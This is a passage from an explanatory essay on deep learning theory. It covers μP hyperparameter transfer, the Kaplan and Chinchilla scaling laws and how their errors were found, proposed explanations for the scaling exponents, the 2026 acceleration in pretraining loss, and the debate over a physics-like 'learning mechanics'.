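Kosson and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption that updates line up with inputs, which held only briefly at the start of training. An update based on a single example points along that example's input. In their experiments, each update combined about a million tokens, while each layer had at most about 6,000 inputs, so each token's contribution was soon outweighed by the others. From then on, the same proportional change in the weights had about the same effect at every width, so μP's smaller steps were no longer appropriate.

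On this account, μP mainly makes early updates smaller. With m = 16, the first updates are 16 times smaller than they would be without it, and the difference gradually disappears. Kosson and colleagues replaced μP with a learning rate that started at a sixteenth of its usual value and rose exponentially. This schedule could also transfer well, but it needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup didn't work.

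If they are right, μP, like batch normalization, works partly for reasons other than those its inventors gave. Unlike batch normalization, however, μP was derived from a theory, and that theory's assumptions are precise enough for other people to measure where they fail.

### Why narrow networks predict wide ones

A theorem about infinite width does not show that 256 units are enough, as Yang and colleagues acknowledged in a section on what they called a theoretical puzzle. Transfer is useful only if the small network is wide enough that widening it further would barely change its best learning rate but would still lower its loss. If the loss had also stopped improving with width, there would be no point in training the large network. Yang and colleagues had no explanation for why such widths exist.

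Until 2025, no one had proved that the best learning rate settles at a fixed value as a deep network gets wider. Hayou then proved it for deep linear networks trained by gradient descent, with the first and last layers held fixed. For a single training example whose squared inputs average 1, the best rate for the first step approaches 1/L as width grows, where L is the number of trained layers. With four trained layers, the limit is 0.25. The distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width, so making the network four times as wide halves the bound on that distance. Under conventional scaling, the best rate for the first step shrinks to zero as width grows. Hayou also proved that the best rate settles for longer training, provided the infinitely wide network has only one best rate, but he did not show how quickly.

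Copying a learning rate from a small model to a large one is useful only if the best rate settles quickly enough as width grows. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) worked out how quickly in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. Suppose the loss at width n exceeds its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to n^(−a), and the best learning rate differs from its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to n^(−b). Near its lowest point, the loss curves like a parabola, so using a slightly wrong rate raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the error, n^(−2b). For a large enough budget, tuning a small model and copying the settings beats tuning the large one directly only if 2b is greater than a.

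They proved that this happens in one case, the random features that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The setting to tune there is a penalty on large weights, and both a and b are at least 1. Making the small model ten times as wide brings its loss ten times closer to the limit, but cuts the extra loss from using its penalty in a larger model about a hundredfold.

They also found cases where μP did not help. When a two-layer network learned to tell whether a point lay inside a sphere, its best learning rate kept drifting as the width grew, so copying the rate from a narrower network had no clear advantage over tuning it directly. In another artificial task, the best rate looked stable up to a width of 8,192 and then jumped, so checking transfer only on the narrower networks would not have revealed the problem.

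So something about real data and real networks must make transfer work. One proposed explanation is that μP keeps the sharpness of the loss, which limits the size of a stable step, consistent across widths. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Lorenzo Noci and colleagues showed this consistency in 2024. It could keep the best learning rate steady, but Ghosh and colleagues consider the connection unclear.

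Ghosh and colleagues propose that a few directions in each weight matrix account for most of the fall in the loss. In their account, these directions behave almost identically at every width and largely determine the best learning rate. The many remaining directions improve wide networks but are not very sensitive to the rate. Measurements on a small transformer trained with Adam fit this explanation. The 60 most important directions in each matrix produced most of the improvement, by nearly the same amount at each width, and the best rate at width 128 was still nearly the best at 2,048. They describe this evidence as qualitative because precise measurements would take too much computation.

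With Muon, the improvement was spread over many more directions, and the learning rate copied from width 128 did noticeably worse in wide networks than the best rate. Two months earlier, Kosson and colleagues had suggested that optimizers like Muon might offer a simpler way to control how fast features change. That suggestion may not conflict with this result, since Ghosh and colleagues tested Muon only on a four-layer transformer.

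## Scaling laws: reliable prediction without an explanation

μP helps an engineer choose the learning rate for a large model, but it is no help in deciding how large the model should be or how much text to train it on. Developers of language models make that decision with scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate the loss to the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation. These are probably the most useful predictive laws in deep learning. Nobody has derived them from anything more basic, and the two best-known ones contained mistakes.

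### From error curves to a budget rule

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger datasets. In all four fields the error fell roughly as a power of the amount of data, D:

error ≈ a/D^β

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line, which is easy to extend. The exponent β lay between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task, whereas existing theories suggested 0.5 or 1. Halving the error takes four times as much data if β is 0.5, but about 20,000 times as much if β is 0.07. Hestness and colleagues also found that a better architecture moved the line down but did not seem to make it steeper.

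In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted similar curves to transformers over more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss fell smoothly as model size, dataset size and training computation grew, and the shape of the network had little effect. They then worked out how to divide additional computation between larger models and more training text. The best number of parameters grew as the 0.73 power of the computation, so with ten times the computation, the model should be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fitted this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens too.

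In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term with N is the loss added because the model is finite, much like approximation error, and the term with D is the loss added because the training data is finite. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, presumably because text is partly unpredictable.

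The formula can compare Gopher with a model a quarter of its size that reads almost five times as much text:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla has the lower predicted loss, because its extra training text reduces the loss more than its smaller size increases it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the two runs need similar amounts of computation, 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test the prediction. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

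The 2020 formula for model size and data gives the opposite ranking, with a loss of 1.63 for the 280-billion-parameter model and 1.69 for the smaller one. (These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the two groups used different text.)

### What went wrong in 2020 and 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, but the 2020 team had used one schedule length for all its models, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules of the right length. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 law and then changing one thing at a time until they got the 2022 law. They found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential to the 2022 result.

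The disagreement arose partly because Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that convert to and from tokens. This omits about 26 million of the roughly 45 million parameters in a transformer with six layers and a width of 512, but less than half a percent of those in GPT-3. The counted size of a model therefore grows faster than its real size, which inflates the exponent. Also in 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed most of the disagreement to this omission combined with the small scale of the 2020 experiments.

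Porian and colleagues also found a problem with warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 team gave every model 3,000 warmup steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in all. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters would finish training after 200 million tokens, while its learning rate was still rising. On a small compute budget, the best choice therefore seemed to be a tiny model that trained for long enough to get past the warmup. Larger budgets removed this problem, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really does. The rest of the disagreement disappeared when Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer separately for each model size, which included raising Adam's β₂ for small batches.

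The 2022 formula also had an error. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the published constants give an optimum of about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or more than 90 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods had both given an optimum close to Chinchilla's actual size. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from the paper's graphs and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These constants give an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla. They also calculated that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

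The original team traced the mistake to their fitting program. It averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit.

This second mistake had little effect, because the loss changes slowly near the best choice. Even by the published formula, the 32-billion-parameter model's loss would be less than 0.01 below Chinchilla's. The 2020 mistake wasted a lot of computation. By the corrected constants, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would match Gopher's loss with half the training computation, and it would also take much less computation to run.

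A derivation would have caught these errors earlier only if it had supplied the exponents. A theory implying that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion would have made the figure of 0.73 look suspicious at once. In 2020, however, nobody had a theory for language that implied more than the existence of some power law, which is compatible with both papers.

The researchers did have another kind of warning, because some of their own results were inconsistent. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, where the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss that the data allow. They suggested that transformers might reach their best possible performance at this point. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their formula favored smaller models than their other methods did, and offered a reason for it. People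 eventually found both mistakes by pursuing these discrepancies, which is rigor in Rahimi and Recht's sense and did not require a theorem.

### Where the exponents might come from

One explanation starts from the dimension of the data. A network with N parameters can divide a d-dimensional region into roughly N cells, each about N^(−1/d) across. If the network is close to linear within each cell, its error there is proportional to the width of the cell squared. The loss behaves like the square of the error, so it falls as

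N^(−4/d)

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed this in 2020. The d in the formula is the number of independent ways in which realistic inputs vary, which is usually far smaller than the number of inputs. The theory therefore avoids the impossible lookup table in the universal approximation proof. The theory did well on artificial data whose dimension the researchers could set.

The theory is harder to test for language. The 2020 exponent for model size was 0.076, which implies about 53 dimensions, while the corrected 2022 exponent implies between 11 and 12. Differences in the text can't explain a gap that large. The 2022 formula includes a constant floor, E, and subtracting a floor from the loss makes the remainder fall proportionally faster. The 2020 formula had no such constant, so the two exponents measure different things, and any explanation of the exponent has to specify which formula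 it refers to.

Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) started from the task instead. They assumed that predicting text requires many separate skills, and that the k-th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). If a network has room for n skills and learns the most common ones first, its remaining loss comes from the rarer skills, whose total frequency is proportional to n^(−α). With limited data, the network learns only the skills that occur often enough, which gives a data exponent of α/(1 + α).

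So the theory links two numbers that people had measured separately. It gives a data exponent of 0.25 for the published value α = 0.34, which is fairly close to the published exponent of 0.28. It gives 0.26 for the corrected α of 0.348, but the corrected measurement is 0.366, so the theory fits the mistaken constants better than the corrected ones. It may still describe some tasks well, but agreement with a single pair of fitted numbers was weak evidence for it.

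A third proposal, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore in 2025, relies on superposition. A layer of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers, but language has many more than m features to represent. The network therefore stores features as overlapping directions, which interfere slightly with one another. For random directions in m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. If interference dominates the loss, the loss above its floor should fall as 1/m, almost regardless of how common each feature is. Liu and colleagues found roughly this relationship in open language models. If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count N grows as m³, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for model size, close to the measured 0.348. If only width grows, N grows as m² and the exponent is 1/2. The argument doesn't give the exponent for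 data.

All of these arguments lead to a power law, so we can't tell which is right from a straight line on a log-log graph, and more than one could be partly right. A better test is to measure some property of the data, calculate the exponent from it, and only then train the networks. Theorists can do this for kernel machines, including the frozen-feature limit of wide networks. Blake Bordelon and colleagues showed in 2020 how to calculate the learning curves of kernel machines from the kernel and the data.

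The nearest attempt for language models is by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), who used two measurements of the text itself. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, which they describe as n^(−b) at distance n. The other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. The uncertainty that a context of n tokens leaves, above its eventual floor, falls as n^(−c). With D training tokens, random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√D, so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance where n^(−b) equals 1/√D. That distance is D^(1/(2b)). A model that uses all the context up to there and nothing beyond it has an excess loss proportional to

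D^(−c/(2b))

If b were 1 and c were 0.3, for example, the exponent would be 0.15, and ten times as much text would cut the excess loss by 29%. The formula has no adjustable parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The measured exponents matched the calculated exponents well.

This is an advance on explaining an exponent after measuring it. But the result covers only the limit on data, not model size or the best way to divide a budget, and the experiments were small. Researchers also need a trained model to estimate the uncertainty that remains after a long context, because long passages repeat too rarely to measure it by counting. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, still list predicting scaling laws as an open problem.

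### The acceleration of 2026

Engineers could use the laws without an explanation of why they hold. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase that was not in the training data.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a much longer record on the same kind of text in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that companies should track the loss of their base models, which have finished pretraining on text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. His chart shows log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

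Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the points on the chart for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, excluding the point for an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%. The size of the speedup depends on the fit, and METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

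A scaling law with fixed constants implies the opposite pattern if computation grows at a steady rate. With the corrected 2022 constants and the best mix of parameters and data, every tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the loss above E. Starting from Chinchilla's level of computation, that loss falls from 0.157 to 0.104, then to 0.069, so the second tenfold increase lowers it less than the first. OpenAI's test text is different, but the slowdown follows from the shape of the formula, not the particular numbers.

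The chart plots loss against date, which is not a variable in the scaling-law formula, so it does not show that the laws failed in 2026. A test would need training computation on the horizontal axis, which is the plot Raschka wanted to see.

The flat part of the curve may be as unusual as the steep part. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect within a few months. If so, a scaling law would predict roughly the pattern on the chart, with little change while the scale stays the same and then a rapid fall. Anthropic's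 record gives this some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, which METR thinks may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the chart doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If a new tokenizer covers the same passage in 200 tokens instead of 250, an equally good model's loss per token rises by a quarter, which would hide progress made around the time of the change. He also passes on Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and notes that the test set is small, though he doubts that its size explains the shape. Critics have also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are.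 Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the three results agreed closely. This weakens the objection about code, although OpenAI's models may differ from open ones.

### When the methods improve

The constants in a scaling law are specific to a particular training recipe, which includes the architecture, the optimizer and the training text. Within that recipe, the law can predict the loss of a larger run, as it did for GPT-4, but it doesn't predict how well a different recipe would perform.

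The simplest assumption is that a better method has the same effect as more computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) modifies the Hoffmann formula so that the effective number of parameters and tokens grows over time, which means a newer model can reach a lower loss with the same resources. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years of research have the same effect as using eight times the computation, which by the corrected constants removes about 31% of the loss above E. Steady progress of this kind makes the loss fall faster than added computation alone would, but it doesn't produce a sudden bend in the curve.

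The assumption fails if a method helps large models more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixtures of experts, which might save only about 10% at 10²⁰ operations but be worth four times the computation at 10²⁵. An engineer who tested the method only at the smaller scale would probably reject it. In the comparison described earlier, Muon's advantage over AdamW instead shrank as the models grew, from 1.4 times to 1.1 times. Engineers have to fit a new curve for each new method to know which case applies.

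Even E is an estimate made by extending a fitted curve to infinity, not a measured property of language. The 2024 correction changed it by 0.13, more than twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Nguyen contrasts regularities like these, which usually hold only in closely related settings, with gravity, which works the same way on the Earth's surface and in the Moon's orbit. Pachocki thinks advances in pretraining could come in a burst as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, but no existing scaling law can predict whether that will happen.

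### From loss to abilities

People buy language models for what they can do, which a forecast of the loss predicts poorly. Suppose a task requires 100 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right with 97% probability succeeds about 5% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time, although the loss on those tokens has fallen by only 0.02. A scaling law forecasts the average loss over all text and doesn't show which tokens the model will predict better, so a small drop could come from a new skill or from slightly better punctuation.

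OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4. It used smaller models to forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems fairly well, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Larger models had been doing worse on one reasoning test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the same complaint about the 2026 chart, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

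Reinforcement learning widens the gap because it comes after pretraining, the stage that the loss measures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

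Ivanov estimated the size of the effect in 19 open reasoning models. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models. The sample is small and may not represent the leading closed models.

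Conversely, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index showed a matching change in trend, according to Techkoll. Researchers at METR hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance to reason before answering, and that improving at this can raise scores while the loss barely changes.

This matters in practice because Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and stay above each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If Ivanov's estimate carried over to the leading models, such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. He also points out that loss need not track ability, because a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it is.

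## The 2026 case for a physics-like theory, and its critics

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging and that it will resemble physics. They propose to call it learning mechanics. Physicists measured many of their laws before they could explain them, and scaling laws are at that stage now. The researchers predict that the explanations will follow.

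### What learning mechanics would predict

Classical generalization bounds cover the worst case and are usually too weak to be useful for large networks. Learning mechanics instead aims to predict the typical behavior of a few aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness. Similarly, insurers can forecast the number of claims next year closely enough to set a price without knowing which drivers will crash or how many claims the worst conceivable year would bring.

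Simon and colleagues want these forecasts to follow mathematically from the architecture, the data, the loss and the learning rule, which would make them explanations as well as predictive laws. Theorists may make assumptions about the weights, but must eventually derive those too. The theory should also reduce the need for tuning, and theorists should specify where it stops working. Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small or specially built networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the rest.

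They offer five kinds of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom.
- Networks often become simpler to describe as their size goes to infinity. The rules of μP came from such a limit.
- Some measurements follow simple laws, including scaling laws and the edge of stability.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters. With plain gradient descent on random batches, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.
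- Different networks often learn similar things. Two image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

The similarity between networks matters because a theory of deep learning would be hopeless if every network needed a separate one. Simon and Daniel Kunin, the other lead author, discussed the limits of that similarity in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's work. Josh Albrecht, the company's technology chief, pointed out that the training data must overlap, since a network trained only on red images can't learn the same representations as one trained only on blue images. Similarity also depends on how researchers measure it, and Simon expects networks to represent the world in similar ways under some definitions but not others.

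### A network with an exact solution

Rahimi's demonstration used a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, so it would be of little practical use, but training it is more complicated than linear regression because its layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out how such networks learn.

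Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to learn some facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each has its own input unit. The eight outputs answer questions, with 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 where the question doesn't apply:

| Question | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it move? | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Does it eat? | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Does it have roots? | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
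| Does it have leaves? | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it have wings? | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it have fins? | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it have bark? | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Does it have petals? | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into separate patterns, each with a strength s. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of 4, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose have a strength of 2 each. Each pattern accounts for s² nonzero answers, so the animal–plant pattern accounts for 16 of the 24.

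For each pattern, let a be the strength of its connection from the input to the hidden layer and b the strength from there to the output. The network reproduces the pattern when ab equals s. If the steps are small, gradient descent changes a and b according to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t counts steps and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

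τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The same equation describes a population that multiplies until it runs out of room. While u is tiny it grows by a steady percentage, which makes almost no visible difference. Then it rises steeply and levels off at s. If u starts at u₀, it gets halfway at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to s, so the network learns strong patterns first.

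Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and every a and b starts at 0.001. The animal–plant pattern reaches half its final strength after about 190 steps, when the weaker patterns have reached only 0.1% of theirs. The weaker patterns reach half strength after about 363 steps. The total squared error drops from 24 to about 8, stays close to 8 for dozens of steps, and then drops again towards zero.

In a single-layer network given the same task, every pattern would have completed the same fraction of its growth at any given time, whatever its strength, so there would be no such steps. Depth therefore changes how a linear network learns, even though it doesn't change what the network can represent.

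The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues found that it was still a good approximation with small random starting weights. It also roughly fitted a network with a nonlinear hidden layer on a task with 32 items and 1,000 features, though they warned that this was "likely to be problem dependent". Their analysis suggested starting deep linear networks from random matrices that preserve lengths, so that the number of training steps needed hardly depends on depth.

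Learning broad distinctions before fine ones resembles how infants' concepts develop, and *Neural networks* (2023) describes work that used deep linear networks to model that development. The same order might help explain generalization. If the strong patterns in a dataset are mostly real and the weak ones mostly noise, a network will learn the real ones first. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones.

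### Objections to the programme

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning itself only recently began to work well, that far more people now work on the theory, and that researchers can test ideas quickly with experiments. They add that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These points make past failure less discouraging, but they aren't evidence that the next decade will go better.

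Another objection is that the networks theorists can solve are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues expect that building up to language models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories can be useful before then, as the rules for scaling hyperparameters have been. The gap is still large, because real networks are nonlinear in both their weights and their data, and theorists have solved only special cases of such networks. A deep linear network is nonlinear in its weights but can only learn linear functions of the data. A very wide network with frozen features can learn nonlinear functions, but its output is linear in its weights. Simon told Imbue that his team has found a promising class of models that are nonlinear in both.

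Some critics think learning mechanics is the wrong level of description because what matters is how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a trained network for the parts that carry out particular tasks. Simon argued in the interview that quantum physics alone can hardly explain thought, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics. This is a reasonable defence of basic research, though it implies that learning mechanics alone will not identify a model's goals.

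A stronger objection is that a complete theory may not exist. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares training a network to teaching a student a skill, and its author strongly suspects that there is no such theory. Learning mechanics could still succeed in that case, because it aims to predict only some of what networks do.

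### Will AI get there first?

Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They answer that theory is already useful and that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. They also think AI is unlikely to suddenly solve the problem alone, and that for a while the breakthroughs will probably come from people working with it.

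That was easier to believe in April 2026 than it is now, because in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

That conjecture had an exact statement, and mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Nobody has stated as exactly what a theory of deep learning must prove. Much of the work is deciding what to measure, and even "feature" has no agreed definition. But other parts are precise enough for AI to attempt. A system could propose a formula for a scaling exponent, train networks and check the formula against the results without human help.

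If AI found the theory, the prediction in the paper's title would still come true, since it doesn't depend on who finds the theory. The objection is about whether people should spend their careers looking for it. The argument from oversight is the strongest, but it requires a theory that people can understand, and AI might be able to write one.

### Weak applications and a narrower aim

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC (2026) found the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case that it would be broad or useful. According to the review, theorists have mostly used learning mechanics to explain known facts. The main exception is μP and similar scaling rules, which LawrenceC thinks engineers could have found by experiment or from a toy model. Deep learning engineers also told LawrenceC that this kind of theory had not helped them with language models. Simon, however, told Imbue that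 μP was a breakthrough and that some form of it is now "baked into" how people scale up models. Companies publish too little to establish which account is right.

LawrenceC also objects that the programme gives up too much. Learning mechanics would describe training in aggregate, so it would not reveal which algorithm a particular network had learned, and nobody could use it to audit that network. Simon and colleagues leave such questions largely to mechanistic interpretability. That division of labour is sensible, but it means the paper's title overstates what the programme would deliver.

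In a later post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC gave the theorists more credit. LawrenceC had attributed μP to the genius of one researcher, Greg Yang, but then found that Yang had built on earlier work by a Google Brain team, which had calculated how signals travel through very wide networks with random weights. So μP came out of several years of cumulative work that made testable predictions, and experiments confirmed some of them. This is better evidence of a developing science than a single lucky result would be. LawrenceC now suggests this work to mathematically inclined newcomers who ask what to study, but still calls it "far from established" that a theory will explain why networks generalize, why some architectures work, or which features networks learn.

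### Is the missing theory about data?

A commenter on the review argued instead that if sophisticated theories of learning have so little to offer the best language models, that is evidence that the important complexity lies in the data. For example, nobody has a principled way to work out from the tasks' loss functions alone the obvious fact that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. A theory of data would have to describe the structure that makes training on one task help with another.

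In the deep linear network, for example, the equation takes the strengths 4, 2 and 2 as given and predicts when the network will learn each pattern. It does not explain why the animal–plant contrast is the strongest; that depends on the table of facts.

LawrenceC replied that theory had already failed to connect with practice in 2016, so its failure in 2026 adds little evidence. The random-label experiment had shown by then that an explanation of generalization must refer to the data or to the function the network has to learn. LawrenceC also thought that much simpler models, such as models of superposition, had been more productive than the elaborate mathematics. Finally, LawrenceC asked why a theory of data should be useful when theories of learning were not. The learning procedure must matter as well, since a rock cannot generalize from any amount of data.

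Simon and colleagues want both theories and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. They already know some patterns it would have to cover, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages and the structure that images and sounds have at many scales. Simon is sympathetic to the idea that "the complexity is in the data, not the model", because a comparatively short program can describe a transformer. Kunin admitted that theorists sometimes leave the data until last.

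Cagnetta and colleagues used two measurements of the text to predict how loss falls as the amount of text grows. Their result partly answers LawrenceC's last question, because it shows that a small theory of data can yield a correct prediction, though not yet one that engineers need.

### Explanations of curiosities

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) complain instead that researchers spend too much effort explaining oddities that rarely appear in practice, and they give three examples.

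In double descent, the error on new data falls as a network grows, then rises, then falls again. This seems to contradict the textbook advice to stop enlarging a model once it starts to overfit. But the effect usually disappears with suitable regularization and generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models.

In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data until its test accuracy suddenly jumps much later. Researchers see this mostly on small artificial tasks, such as arithmetic puzzles.

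The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small one that could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. The usual way to find the small network is to train the large one first, so this doesn't save any training. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis with a colleague, has since said he doesn't think people should work on it as a research area.

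By June 2025 the three papers that introduced these phenomena had 7,272 citations between them. Jeffares and van der Schaar offered a parody to show how easily an explanation can fit. They rounded a network's parameters, counted the prime numbers among them, and found that the count tracked test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking. An engineer who believed this explanation might waste time trying to control the number of primes.

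They conclude that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it carries over to other settings and helps in practice. A controlled experiment would also show that the parody's explanation is wrong. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and constants of one layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged. But it changes which rounded numbers are prime, so the primes can't determine performance. The noise test on batch normalization worked in much the same way.

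Jeffares and van der Schaar don't want researchers to ignore oddities, because they take few resources to study and can correct broader theories. Research on grokking, for example, exposed a numerical problem in softmax and led to a more stable version. One objection is that nobody can know in advance which research will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. This is fair, but early estimates can be very noisy. An engineer in 2013 would have had little reason to expect research on networks without nonlinearities to be useful.

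### What would count as success

*The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)* (2026), by a researcher who has had to defend the subject on the academic job market, calls questions about the value of theory "dramatically underspecified". People in the debate do want different things from a theory. Simon and colleagues would accept accurate predictions from first principles, even about isolated parts of training. Simon hopes these parts will connect within about a decade, but doesn't expect a complete guarantee for a while. Jeffares and van der Schaar want insights that improve practice beyond the case that produced them. LawrenceC wants clear benefits to language models and an account of what networks learn.

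Albrecht conceded to Imbue's listeners that all this work might only make systems 10% more efficient. That would be valuable to a company that spends billions of dollars on training, and Jeffares and van der Schaar could count it as a success, but it would do little to answer LawrenceC's doubts about breadth.

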